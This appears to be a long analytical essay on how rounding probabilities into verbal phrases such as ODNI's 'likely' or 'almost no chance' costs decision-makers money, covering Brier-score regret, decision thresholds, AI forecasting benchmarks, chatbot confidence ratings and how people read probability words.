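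In the other case the estimate is 5% and protection costs $40,000, so the threshold is 4%. The adviser says "almost no chance", which the user reads as 3%, so she doesn't protect herself. Her expected loss is $50,000, which she could have avoided for $40,000, so a shift of two percentage points has cost her $10,000 in expectation. She is unlikely to notice, because there is a 95% chance that the event won't happen and she will be $40,000 better off for not buying protection. If it does happen, she will be $960,000 worse off.

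The $10,000 loss also depends on an arbitrary choice by the adviser, because 5% is on the border between two phrases on ODNI's scale. If the adviser had chosen "very unlikely", the user would have read it as 12.5%, protected herself, and lost nothing, even though 12.5% is much further from 5% than 3% is.

### Averaging over thresholds

An adviser who doesn't know the user's threshold can still ask how much rounding would cost on average. The simplest assumption is that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The chance that it falls between *r* and *p* is then the distance between them. When it does fall there, it is on average halfway along, so the average regret is L times half that distance. Multiplying the two gives the average regret over all thresholds:

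L × |*r* − *p*| × |*r* − *p*|/2 = L(*r* − *p*)²/2

If *p* is the true chance, rounding it to *r* raises the expected Brier score by (*r* − *p*)². The average regret is therefore half that increase times the amount at stake. Rounding 72% to 67.5% with $1 million at stake costs about $1,000 on average.

The conversion also works on actual outcomes, without assuming that the adviser's estimate is right. Suppose the adviser says 60% and the event happens. Users with thresholds below 60% bought protection, as they would have if they had known the outcome. Users with thresholds above 60% did not, and each lost L when protection would have cost *t*L. Averaged over all thresholds, the excess cost is 0.08L, which is half the Brier score of 0.16 multiplied by L. If the event doesn't happen, users with thresholds below 60% have paid for protection they didn't need, and the average excess cost is 0.18L,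 where 0.18 is half the Brier score of 0.36. Halving a measured change in the Brier score and multiplying by L therefore gives the average change in users' costs. If rounding improves an overconfident adviser's score, as it did for ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates, it also saves users money on average.

Richardson credits this connection to a 1966 paper by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, credit a paper by Shuford and others from the same year. Flores and colleagues equate the Brier score with the average cost, but averaging the costs in their own table gives half the Brier score. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, also includes the factor of one half. The factor makes no difference when comparing two advisers, but leaving it out would double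 every dollar figure here.

An even spread of thresholds can also describe one person with many decisions. Suppose a warehouse manager has 100 crates, each worth $10,000, that a flood would ruin. Moving the easiest one costs $100, the next $200, and so on up to $10,000, so the thresholds run from 1% to 100%. If the chance of a flood is 72% but she acts as if it were 67.5%, she makes the right decision about 95 crates, and either choice is equally good for the one with a threshold of 72%. She wrongly leaves behind the four with thresholds from 68% to 71%, at a total expected cost of $1,000. The formula gives almost the same total.

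### The average cost of a bin

To find the cost of a whole vocabulary, suppose that the adviser's estimates fall evenly across a bin of width *w* and that the reader takes the midpoint. The rounding errors then run evenly from −*w*/2 to *w*/2, and their average square is

(1/*w*) ∫ *x*² d*x*, from −*w*/2 to *w*/2, = *w*²/12.

With seven equal bins, *w* is 1/7 and the average squared error is 0.0017. Halving this and multiplying by $1 million gives an average regret of $850 per decision. The table shows the average regret for several vocabularies when estimates and thresholds are both spread evenly. For ODNI's scale, the estimates run from 1% to 99%, and the wide bins count for more because more estimates fall in them.

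| Vocabulary | Average squared error | Decisions changed | Average regret | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole percentages | 0.000008 | 0.25% | $4 | $5,000 |
| 7 equal bins | 0.0017 | 3.6% | $850 | $71,000 |
| ODNI's 2015 scale | 0.0033 | 4.7% | $1,700 | $125,000 |
| 3 equal bins | 0.0093 | 8.3% | $4,600 | $167,000 |
| 2 equal bins | 0.0208 | 12.5% | $10,400 | $250,000 |

The average loss depends on the square of the bin width, so the first few extra bins save the most. Going from two bins to seven saves about $9,600 per decision, and going from seven bins to whole percentages saves about another $850.

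Regret is largest when the estimate is at the edge of a bin and the threshold is right beside the midpoint, where it approaches half the width of the bin times the stake. If the adviser calls an 80% chance "likely" and the user's threshold is 68%, she takes the word to mean 67.5%, the midpoint of the bin, and declines to spend $680,000 to avoid an expected loss of $800,000. Her regret is $120,000, close to the maximum of $125,000 for that phrase.

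Few decisions come close to this. With seven equal bins, rounding changes one decision in 28, with an average regret of about $24,000 when it does. The other 27 users lose nothing, so the $850 average is not a typical loss, but it is the right figure for someone responsible for many decisions. If an AI adviser answers a million questions with $100 at stake in each, using seven equal bins would cost its users about $85,000 in total, or less than nine cents per question.

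Real estimates are not evenly spread, but the losses from the forecasting tournament can be converted to dollars in the same way. Across all forecasters, rounding to ODNI's scale lost about 0.001 Brier points on the typical question, and rounding to two bins lost about 0.027. With $1 million at stake, these losses come to $500 and $13,500. The tournament forecasts lost less than evenly spread ones on ODNI's scale and more with two bins, because so many of them were near 0 or 100%.

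### Real thresholds are mostly low

All these averages give a threshold of 3% the same weight as one of 50% or 97%. Few studies have estimated real thresholds, but those Richardson lists are all low:

| Decision | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Drying raisins | 3% |
| Protecting orchards | 2–5% |
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 1–12% |
| Gritting winter roads | 12.5% |

These are only a handful of weather-related businesses, and people may have studied them because cheap protection against a large loss makes a good example. But the pattern is unsurprising, since people buy protection mostly when it is much cheaper than the loss.

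An adviser with only two bins would be useless to every business in the table. Its lowest message, read as 25%, is above all their thresholds, so they would protect themselves every day whatever it said. Seven equal bins are not much better for the raisin growers and orchardists, because the midpoint of the lowest bin, 7.1%, is still above their thresholds. ODNI's scale has narrow bins at the ends, so it includes a phrase low enough for an orchardist with a threshold of 4% to decide not to protect. That makes it clearly the better scale for her, even though its average regret is twice that of seven equal bins when thresholds are evenly spread.

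Even ODNI's scale can fail badly at a particular threshold. Its phrase "very unlikely" covers estimates from 5% to 20%, and the road crew's threshold of 12.5% is the midpoint of that range. A crew that hears the phrase therefore has no reason to prefer gritting to staying at home. If the adviser's estimates are spread evenly across the range, the crew will make the wrong choice half the time. With $1 million at stake, its average regret is about $19,000, which is 20 times the phrase's average regret when thresholds are spread evenly. The raisin growers have the same problem with "almost no chance", which has a midpoint of 3%.

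### Other spreads, other scores

The Brier score corresponds to an even spread of thresholds, and other spreads correspond to other scores. Schervish proved this in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Levinstein explains the theorem through a woman called Alice who doesn't yet know which decisions she will face. She gives each possible threshold *t* a weight *m*(*t*), which is the probability density of facing a decision with that threshold times the expected stakes if she does. If she holds a probability *x* and the event happens, she will have gone wrong on every decision with a threshold above *x*. If it doesn't happen, she will have gone wrong on every decision with a threshold below *x*. Her expected losses in the two cases are

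∫ (1 − *t*) *m*(*t*) d*t*, from *x* to 1, if the event happens, and

∫ *t* *m*(*t*) d*t*, from 0 to *x*, if it doesn't.

Whatever weights she chooses, these two formulas form a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by stating something other than what she believes. Apart from some degenerate cases, every proper scoring rule arises from some set of weights (*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) has an accessible proof), so choosing a score amounts to choosing which decisions matter.

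Weighting all decision thresholds equally gives the Brier score. Weighting each threshold *t* by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which rises steeply near 0 and 1, gives the logarithmic score. Flores and colleagues describe this second weighting as spread evenly over the logarithm of the odds, so thresholds from 1% to 2% count as much as thresholds from 50% to 67%.

The choice of scoring rule can change which of two rounding errors is worse. On the Brier score, rounding 72% to 67.5% has five times the expected loss of rounding 5% to 3%. On the logarithmic score, rounding 5% to 3% is about 20% worse than rounding 72% to 67.5%. An adviser whose users mostly insure against unlikely losses should give more weight to the logarithmic score.

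The choice of scoring rule also matters when developers train a model to forecast. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one language model on about 7,000 questions from the news, rewarding each copy with one of five proper scoring rules. One rule gave the most weight to thresholds around 12.5%. In theory, all five rules reward the same honest answer, but the resulting models differed. The model trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated, and the one trained on the Brier score was best at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. The main comparison used a single training run per rule, so chance may explain some of the differences.

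A score can also leave out irrelevant thresholds. Flores and colleagues average the loss only over a range that experts consider plausible. They test this on tamoxifen, which doctors give to women at high risk of breast cancer. The suggested risk thresholds for prescribing it are 1.66%, 2% and 3%, depending on the guideline. One model, adjusted to focus on the 2% threshold, had a much worse overall Brier score than the others (0.0415 against 0.0263), but between 1.66% and 3% it had the lowest average loss, about 18% below the rest. A hospital that chose by the overall score would have rejected the best model for this decision.

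All three tamoxifen thresholds fall within the range ODNI assigns to "almost no chance". A doctor who read that phrase as 3% and used the 2% threshold would offer the drug to every woman whose risk was described that way, including those whose risk was only 1%.

Narrowing the range of possible thresholds also changes the average loss in dollars. With $1 million at stake, rounding 5% to 3% costs $200 on average if the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and $5,000 if it is certain to be between 1% and 5%.

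### Rare disasters

"Almost no chance" covers probabilities from 1% to 5%. With $1 million at stake, the expected loss could therefore be anywhere from $10,000 to $50,000, and a user deciding how much to spend on protection would want to know where in that range her risk fell. The scale has no phrase for probabilities below 1%, so she also couldn't tell a risk of one in 200 from a risk of one in a million.

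In Levinstein's example, he would pay a good deal for fire insurance if he put the chance of his house burning down in the coming year at 1%, but not if he put it at 0.01%. A person might call either probability "very unlikely" in conversation. Suppose the house is worth $400,000 and a policy costs $1,000, so the threshold for buying is 0.25%. Someone whose true risk is 1% but who acts on 0.01% goes without insurance and has a regret of $3,000. Averaged over thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the regret would be about $20.

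Extra precision eventually stops affecting a decision, but the point at which it does depends on the stakes. Levinstein says that one in a million and one in ten million are practically the same to him, because he would go uninsured at either. But if an event would cost $100 billion, its expected cost is $100,000 at one in a million and $10,000 at one in ten million, so someone deciding whether to spend $50,000 to prevent it would need to know which probability was right.

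### When a recommendation is enough

An adviser that knows the user's threshold can compare its estimate with that threshold and tell the user what to do. If it knew the shop owner's costs, it could say "buy the backup" at 72% and "don't" at 68%, and she would make the same decisions as she would with the exact probabilities. Two phrases are enough because the boundary between them is at her threshold of 70% rather than at 50%. The adviser needs to know only the ratio of cost to loss, not how much money is at stake.

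Less precise advice can lead to a worse decision when the adviser's cutoff differs from the probability at which the user should act. Wilks invents a set of perfectly calibrated forecasts for bad weather that happens 30% of the time. He then supposes the forecaster announces only "adverse weather" or "no adverse weather", with the cutoff at either 30% or 50%. The table uses his figures to compare two users who each stand to lose $1 million, one who can protect herself for $50,000 and one who can do so for $500,000.

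| What the user follows | Average cost, threshold 5% | Average cost, threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities | $35,500 | $238,000 |
| The historical frequency alone | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Yes or no, cutoff at 30% | $58,500 | $261,000 |
| Yes or no, cutoff at 50% | $103,000 | $238,000 |

For the user with a threshold of 50%, an announcement with a 50% cutoff is as good as the full probabilities. If the user with a threshold of 5% followed the same announcement, she would pay almost three times as much as she would with the probabilities, and twice as much as she would if she ignored the forecaster and always protected herself. Moving the cutoff to 30% helps her but hurts the first user. Wilks describes a forecaster who chooses the cutoff as "usurping the role of the decision makers" without knowing their circumstances.

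She doesn't have to follow the forecast. If she knows that bad weather still follows 12.6% of the "no adverse weather" announcements, she will protect herself anyway and pay $50,000. An informed user can always ignore the forecast and do no worse than she would without it. But then she gains nothing from it, even though the adviser had information that would have saved her $14,500.

Real forecasts show a similar pattern. In Richardson's study of the European weather centre's five-day rain forecasts, a single yes-or-no forecast was of no use to anyone with a threshold below 20% or above 60%. Probabilities from many runs of the model helped a much wider range of users, and helped all of them more. Some of this advantage came from having many runs instead of one, so it overstates the benefit of using probabilities. Wilks's comparison avoids this problem because every row uses the same estimates.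 Nelson and Winter also concluded in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions* (1960) that forecasters could make their forecasts more valuable by communicating them better, without improving their skill.

An adviser will often not know the threshold, even when it has only one user. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment would be. The threshold can also change from day to day. Wilks describes a model of a lettuce farmer deciding each day whether to irrigate. The chance of rain at which she should irrigate depends on the date, how wet the soil is, the temperature, and the forecast for the day after. An adviser could work out the threshold if she supplied these details, but if only she has them, a probability of rain is more useful to her than "irrigate".

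A recommendation also goes out of date when the costs change. Suppose the adviser estimates a 68% chance of a late delivery and tells the shop owner not to buy the $700 backup. Another supplier then offers her one for $650. That lowers her threshold to 65%, so she should now buy, but she can't tell that from "don't buy". If the adviser had told her the 68% estimate, she could have worked it out without asking again.

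A recommendation also doesn't show how close the decision was, which matters if she could find out more before committing. Suppose a phone call to the courier would tell her for certain whether the delivery will be late. The adviser would say "buy the backup" whether the probability of a late delivery is 72% or 99%. At 72%, the call is worth up to $196, because there is a 28% chance it would save her the $700 backup. At 99%, it is worth up to $7.

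## Are AI systems' probabilities good enough for the detail to matter?

Coarse rounding worsened superforecasters' Brier scores by about twice as many points as it worsened those of forecasters in general, because more of the detail in superforecasters' numbers was real. The loss when an AI adviser says "likely" instead of giving a probability therefore depends on how well it forecasts. The best specialised AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters. A chatbot that gives a percentage without doing any research is much less accurate, so replacing its percentage with a word loses less useful detail.

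### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a continuing test in which AI systems forecast events that have not yet happened. The organisation that runs it announced in July 2026 that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, puts a system from the company Cassi AI first, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also at that level. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries the figure is 14% to 16%. These results fail to show a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. (The institute's headline hedges with "likely" and gives no percentage.)

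Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which the institute generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, where a crowd's forecast or a betting price already exists.

The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different ones since, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. On market questions, the institute adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed these scores from the public data. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017. Cassi beat the market by 0.022 on other questions.

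These margins are small enough for vocabulary to matter. Rounding well-calibrated, evenly spread estimates to seven equal bins worsens the average score by 0.0017, a tenth of the superforecasters' margin. Rounding them to two bins worsens it by 0.021, more than the whole margin, so someone who heard these forecasts only as "likely" or "unlikely" would get more accurate estimates from the market price.

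### A fair race?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects to the human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but most of its facts are undisputed. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better. The institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Those 57 market questions make up half of the superforecasters' overall score, and some of them, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are similar to dataset questions.

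Dominus found little sign that the different question sets favoured one side. Correcting for the mix of easy and hard market questions shifted the margin by only 0.0006 in the superforecasters' favour.

Metaculus runs a live comparison that avoids the old baseline. Its professional forecasters and the AI bots answer the same questions at about the same time, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team averaged −20, equivalent to saying 57% when the professionals said 70% and the event happened. In spring 2026 it averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the latest season, which is equivalent to 69.8% against 70% and far from statistically significant. Four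 of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that its professionals had led every quarterly competition "by a large margin". Neither 2026 result fits that description. On the same scale, rounding well-calibrated forecasts to seven equal bins loses about 0.3 to 0.4 points in the middle of the range, which is more than the professionals' lead in the summer.

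The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. If the humans come out ahead again, that would matter less for whether rounding loses value than for whether humans or AI systems forecast better. An AI adviser that only matched a superforecaster working alone in 2024 would still be accurate enough that its users would lose something if it used very coarse words.

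### Whose digits are they?

ForecastBench's market questions come with a price from ten days before forecasts are due. A system could repeat that price and score well without doing any forecasting. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) quotes the benchmark's team reporting that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions.

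Most systems would have done better if they had copied the market price they were shown more closely. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The test used the market price on the due date, though Dominus describes it as the price the systems were shown. The due-date price is ten days newer and slightly more accurate. Against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

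The institute also runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. The typical run's Brier score, converted from the institute's index of 100 × (1 − √Brier), was about 0.10 with the price and about 0.235 without it. The score without the price is hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 0.085.

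If an AI adviser copies a market price of 63%, the last digit is worth keeping because it reflects what traders know. But a user who knows about the market can look up the price herself. No market covers the shop owner's question about whether her delivery will be late, so the scores of models that weren't given a market price are more relevant to her, although specialised systems that search for evidence should do better than those baseline models did.

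The Financial Times compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's account of the test, the system did about as well as the market and often relied on market trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI for a time put it below 90%. The Federal Reserve then cut rates. Rounding to seven equal bins would probably have turned all three forecasts into 93%, hiding the superforecasters' greater confidence. Coarse words remove the same kind of difference, although one correct forecast doesn't show that 100% was justified.

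### Forecasting systems and chatbots

The systems at the top of these tables do a lot of work before they give a number. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model produce the final probability. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a FutureSearch system spent five minutes and $8 on the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It cited 212 sources and estimated 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

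This kind of agreement shows that the numbers are not arbitrary, though all three forecasters could be wrong. The two systems agreed less on a US–China treaty to slow AI, which FutureSearch put at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. Both estimates count as "almost no chance" on ODNI's scale, but Preseen's is more than twice as high, which would matter to someone deciding how much to spend preparing for the treaty.

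*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six general models without any of this machinery, asking them for probabilities on Polymarket questions with no search and no market price. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models among them had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Always stating the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216, so the models were better by 0.024 to 0.033. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would gain that much by giving probabilities that typically differ from the overall frequency by 15 to 18 percentage points. These scores may overstate the models' forecasting ability, because the paper lists three of the four as having training data from after June 2025, so they may have seen some of the answers.

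These models are no longer the newest, and search improves forecasts. Metaculus gives many general models the same prompt and a summary of the news, asks each for five forecasts, and combines them. In spring 2026 the best of these bots came 18th out of 173. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised ones and expects them to match top humans by the end of the year.

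He also notes that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. People often ask advisers questions of this kind, such as how likely their pain is to return if they have an operation, or how likely a delivery is to be late if they use a cheaper courier. A good score on ordinary questions may overstate how much precision the answers to conditional questions deserve.

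### Better numbers, and noisier ones

Training can improve a general model's probabilities considerably. Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of one model, each with a different scoring rule, and tested them on 965 questions held out of training. The model had a Brier score of 0.186 before training, and the trained copies scored between 0.165 and 0.173. Always forecasting 28.5%, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.204. The best copies therefore roughly doubled the original model's advantage over a constant forecast, from 0.018 to 0.039.

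The researchers also measured calibration error. They sorted the forecasts into ten bins, compared the average forecast in each bin with how often the events happened, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. The error fell from 0.110, or 11 percentage points, to 0.043 in the copy trained on the logarithmic score. When they repeated that training three times, the error ranged from 0.031 to 0.063.

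An average gap of 11 points adds at least 0.012 (the square of 0.11) to the Brier score, about seven times the average loss from seven equal bins. An average gap of 4.3 points adds at least 0.002, about the same as the loss from those bins. For the untrained model, correcting the numbers therefore matters much more than preserving their last digit. But a user can correct an adviser's errors if she knows their pattern, which she can't do with rounding.

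Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much of each improvement came from bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the variation in forecasts that follows what actually happens, and noise is the rest of the variation. They estimated that most of the gains came from lower bias. The copy trained on the logarithmic score had less noise, and the one trained on the Brier score used more information, but both improved the modelled Brier score by about 10%.

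A language model can give different probabilities when asked the same question again. The researchers collected five answers to each question and scored each answer as well as the median of the five. The difference between the average score of the individual answers and the score of the median is a rough measure of how much the answers vary, because the average Brier score of several answers equals the score of their mean plus their variance. The last column is approximate because it uses the median in place of the mean.

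| Model | Brier score, separate answers | Brier score, median of five | Typical scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.186 | 0.179 | 10 points |
| Trained on logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.163 | 6 points |
| Trained on Brier score | 0.165 | 0.161 | 7 points |

So if one of the trained models gives a probability of 72%, it could easily give 66% or 78% the next time. Suppose its answers about the shop owner's delivery average 72%, with a scatter of 6 or 7 points. Nearly four times in ten, the answer would fall below her 70% threshold and she wouldn't buy the backup. If the true chance is 72%, this mistake costs her only $20 on average, but she might reasonably wonder why the advice had changed overnight.

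The 2 in a single answer of 72% is therefore mostly noise. Rounding still adds error on top of that noise, and if the underlying chances are spread evenly, it adds as much on average to a noisy number as to a steady one. Combining five answers lowered the Brier score by between 0.003 and 0.007, which is more than rounding to seven equal bins would raise it. An AI adviser should therefore first answer the question several times and combine the results. Combining answers did little for calibration, however, because it does not remove a bias that all the answers share.

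### Chatbots' favourite numbers

The percentages chatbots give when people ask how sure they are may have very little detail to lose. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) had six models answer questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions, and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence ratings. Depending on the model, the ratings had about as much variety as two to four numbers used equally often, so a scale of seven phrases could have conveyed more detail.

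The probabilities the models gave most often were also too high. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 most often gave 95%, and was right 85% of the time when it did. Treating Gemini's 100% as 100% rather than 79% adds 0.044 to the expected Brier score, about 26 times the average loss from rounding probabilities into seven equal bins. Translating its "100%" into "almost certain" would still overstate how often it is right.

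Changing the response scale helped a little. Dai and Wang compared confidence scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to its ability at the task. The 0–20 scale scored higher than 0–100 for every model, raising GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. The 0–5 scale was usually the worst.

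Part of this may come from how the researchers measured confidence. They counted it as high if it exceeded 90% or 95% of the scale, and on a scale from 0 to 5 only the top answer qualifies. On the longer scales, the cut-offs fall in different places among the numbers the models give most often. Still, trying a 0–20 scale risks little. Its steps are five percentage points wide, so rounding well-calibrated, evenly spread estimates to the nearest step costs an average of about $100 on a $1 million decision.

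These were quiz questions, which the models mostly answered correctly, and a model's confidence in an answer it has just given differs from a forecast. Forecast probabilities may vary more. But the results are a reason for caution about an adviser that says "95%" to everything, because its percentages look more precise than "very likely" without distinguishing any more cases.

### How to test rounding on AI forecasts

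Nobody seems to have published a test that rounds AI systems' forecasts and rescores them, as Friedman and colleagues did for people's forecasts. Most of the data already exist. According to Dominus, ForecastBench's public files contain 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, from 572 entries. The best forecasts to start with are those from the institute's baseline runs without the market price, because their digits come from the models rather than the market. Researchers could then test the specialised systems separately and report how closely each one's forecasts follow the market.

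Before rounding anything, they should recalibrate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the standard division of the Brier score:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The calculation groups forecasts that state the same probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies differ from the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency, so forecasters can't change it.

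Rounding can accidentally improve reliability, as it did for ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates, but it can't improve resolution, because merging two groups replaces their frequencies with an average. If half of an adviser's events have a 60% chance and half have an 80% chance, calling them all 70% cuts resolution from 0.01 to zero. After recalibration, the reliability term is close to zero, so the amount rounding adds to the score measures the information lost.

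The researchers could recalibrate a system by checking how often events happened on earlier questions when it gave a probability of 60%, 70% and so on, then using those frequencies to correct its probabilities on later questions. Using the same questions for both steps would make the corrections look better than they are. The researchers should also report the results without recalibration, since many users will see the raw probabilities.

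They would then round the later forecasts to ODNI's scale, to seven, three and two equal bins, and to the nearest 10 and 5 percentage points. This would show whether a forecaster who uses five bins would have done better with ten, a question described in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025). Each bin needs two versions, one that uses its midpoint and one that uses the average of the earlier forecasts that fell in it. The midpoint version shows how much a reader loses if she knows only the official range, and the average version shows how much she loses if she also knows where the adviser's forecasts tend to fall within it.

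For each question, researchers should record the change in Brier points, not the percentage change, so that they can convert the average into money. They should also calculate the logarithmic score, because the Brier score gives little credit for foreseeing rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends reporting both scores along with calibration. In its example, half the questions are coin flips and half are events with a 5% chance, and perfectly predicting which of the rare events will happen only improves the average Brier score from about 0.149 to 0.125.

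The test would need about 3,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss from seven equal bins, if the forecasts are well calibrated and evenly spread. For two bins, it would need fewer than 300. Some ForecastBench entries have answered up to 3,076 market questions, but even these may not be quite enough because related questions often resolve together. The 57 that superforecasters answered are far too few for a comparison on the finer scales.

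Measuring noise requires new forecasts, because the test needs several answers from one system to the same question. With five or more answers, researchers could compare the effect of rounding a single answer with the effect of rounding the median. If precision matters more once the noise is gone, rounding should remove a larger share of the median's advantage over a constant forecast than of the single answer's.

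AI systems also allow an experiment that would be very hard to run on people. A person who has already said 72% can't then answer the same question in phrases as if for the first time, but a researcher can give a model the same question and evidence in two separate sessions, asking for a percentage in one and a phrase from ODNI's list in the other. She can assign each phrase a number based on how often events happened when the model used it on earlier questions, then score both sets of answers on later questions. If the phrases score worse than the rounded percentages, asking for words has worsened the model's judgment in addition to making its answers less precise.

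## What number does a reader hear when an AI says "likely"?

A scale of seven phrases loses little accuracy if the reader knows the range each phrase covers. Intelligence analysts can look up ODNI's ranges, but someone who asks a chatbot about a late delivery has no such list and must decide for herself what number "likely" means. People interpret these words so differently that seven phrases without stated ranges lose almost as much accuracy as two bins with them.

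### How widely readings spread

The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases, and released the answers as *CAPphrase* (2026). Thimons (2026) calculated averages and standard deviations (a measure of spread, here in percentage points) from them in *Tidy Tuesday*.

| Phrase | Mean reading | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of readings |
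|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | 3.9% | 6.0 | 1–10% |
| highly unlikely | 9.2% | 12.4 | 1–20% |
| unlikely | 19.0% | 11.3 | 5–30% |
| might happen | 40.0% | 17.7 | 15–60% |
| about even | 50.0% | 3.7 | 50% |
| realistic possibility | 57.0% | 20.5 | 25–80% |
| likely | 72.6% | 10.3 | 60–85% |
| highly likely | 85.3% | 10.9 | 75–95% |
| almost certain | 94.0% | 5.8 | 90–99% |

If all these people were shop owners with a 70% threshold for buying a backup order, at least half would buy on hearing "likely" and at least a tenth would not. "Realistic possibility" is the worst of the phrases. Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that UK intelligence officially uses it for a 40–50% chance, but the median reading was 60%. The quiz-takers were mostly British or American and unusually well educated, so the general public may disagree more about what these words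 mean.

Older research seems more reassuring. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compiled average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, doctors, science writers and others. For most expressions the averages differed only modestly between studies, and Mosteller and Youtz thought an official code of meanings might work. They also found that a modifier such as "very" roughly halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale. Kucharski's data fit this rule well. Halving the distance from "likely" to 100% gives 86.3%, and the mean for "highly likely" was 85.3%. Halving the mean for "unlikely" gives 9.5%, and the mean for "highly unlikely" was 9.2%.

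Even when averages agree across studies, the people within each study can disagree, and an adviser speaks to one person at a time. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. Their answers had a standard deviation of 13.0 points for "likely" and 20.7 for "unlikely". Some participants could see ODNI's numerical ranges for the words, which probably narrowed the spread. Participants who saw only the words gave a best guess within ODNI's range 59% of the time.

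### Why "possible" and "unlikely" are troublesome

"Possible" was the exception in Mosteller and Youtz's compilation because it meant distinctly different things to different people. Petridis and colleagues describe two groups, one that reads the word as near zero and another that reads it as near 50%. Both readings are reasonable. Strictly, "possible" only rules out impossibility, so it fits a chance of 1%. But people seldom mention a 1% chance in conversation, so a listener may assume that the event could easily go either way.

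People also use "possible" in a way that has little to do with the middle of the probability scale. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) studied which outcomes people attach to probability phrases when several could occur. As the title suggests, people use "possible" for the top of the range. If a parcel usually takes three to five days but occasionally takes ten, a courier may say that ten days is "possible". A customer who takes that to mean a 50% chance will greatly overestimate the likelihood of a ten-day wait.

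Readers vary more in how they interpret negative phrases. In Wintle and colleagues' study, the spread for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" was over 20 points, against 13 for their positive counterparts. The researchers suggest that "likely" makes people think of reasons why the event would happen, while "unlikely" points away from the event without naming an alternative. People also pay more attention to events that happen than to events that don't, so they get less practice at judging how often unlikely things occur. The European food safety regulator's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites another finding by Teigen and others that people often use "unlikely" and "improbable" for outcomes that never occur. So one reader may take "unlikely" to mean practically never and another to mean one time in three.

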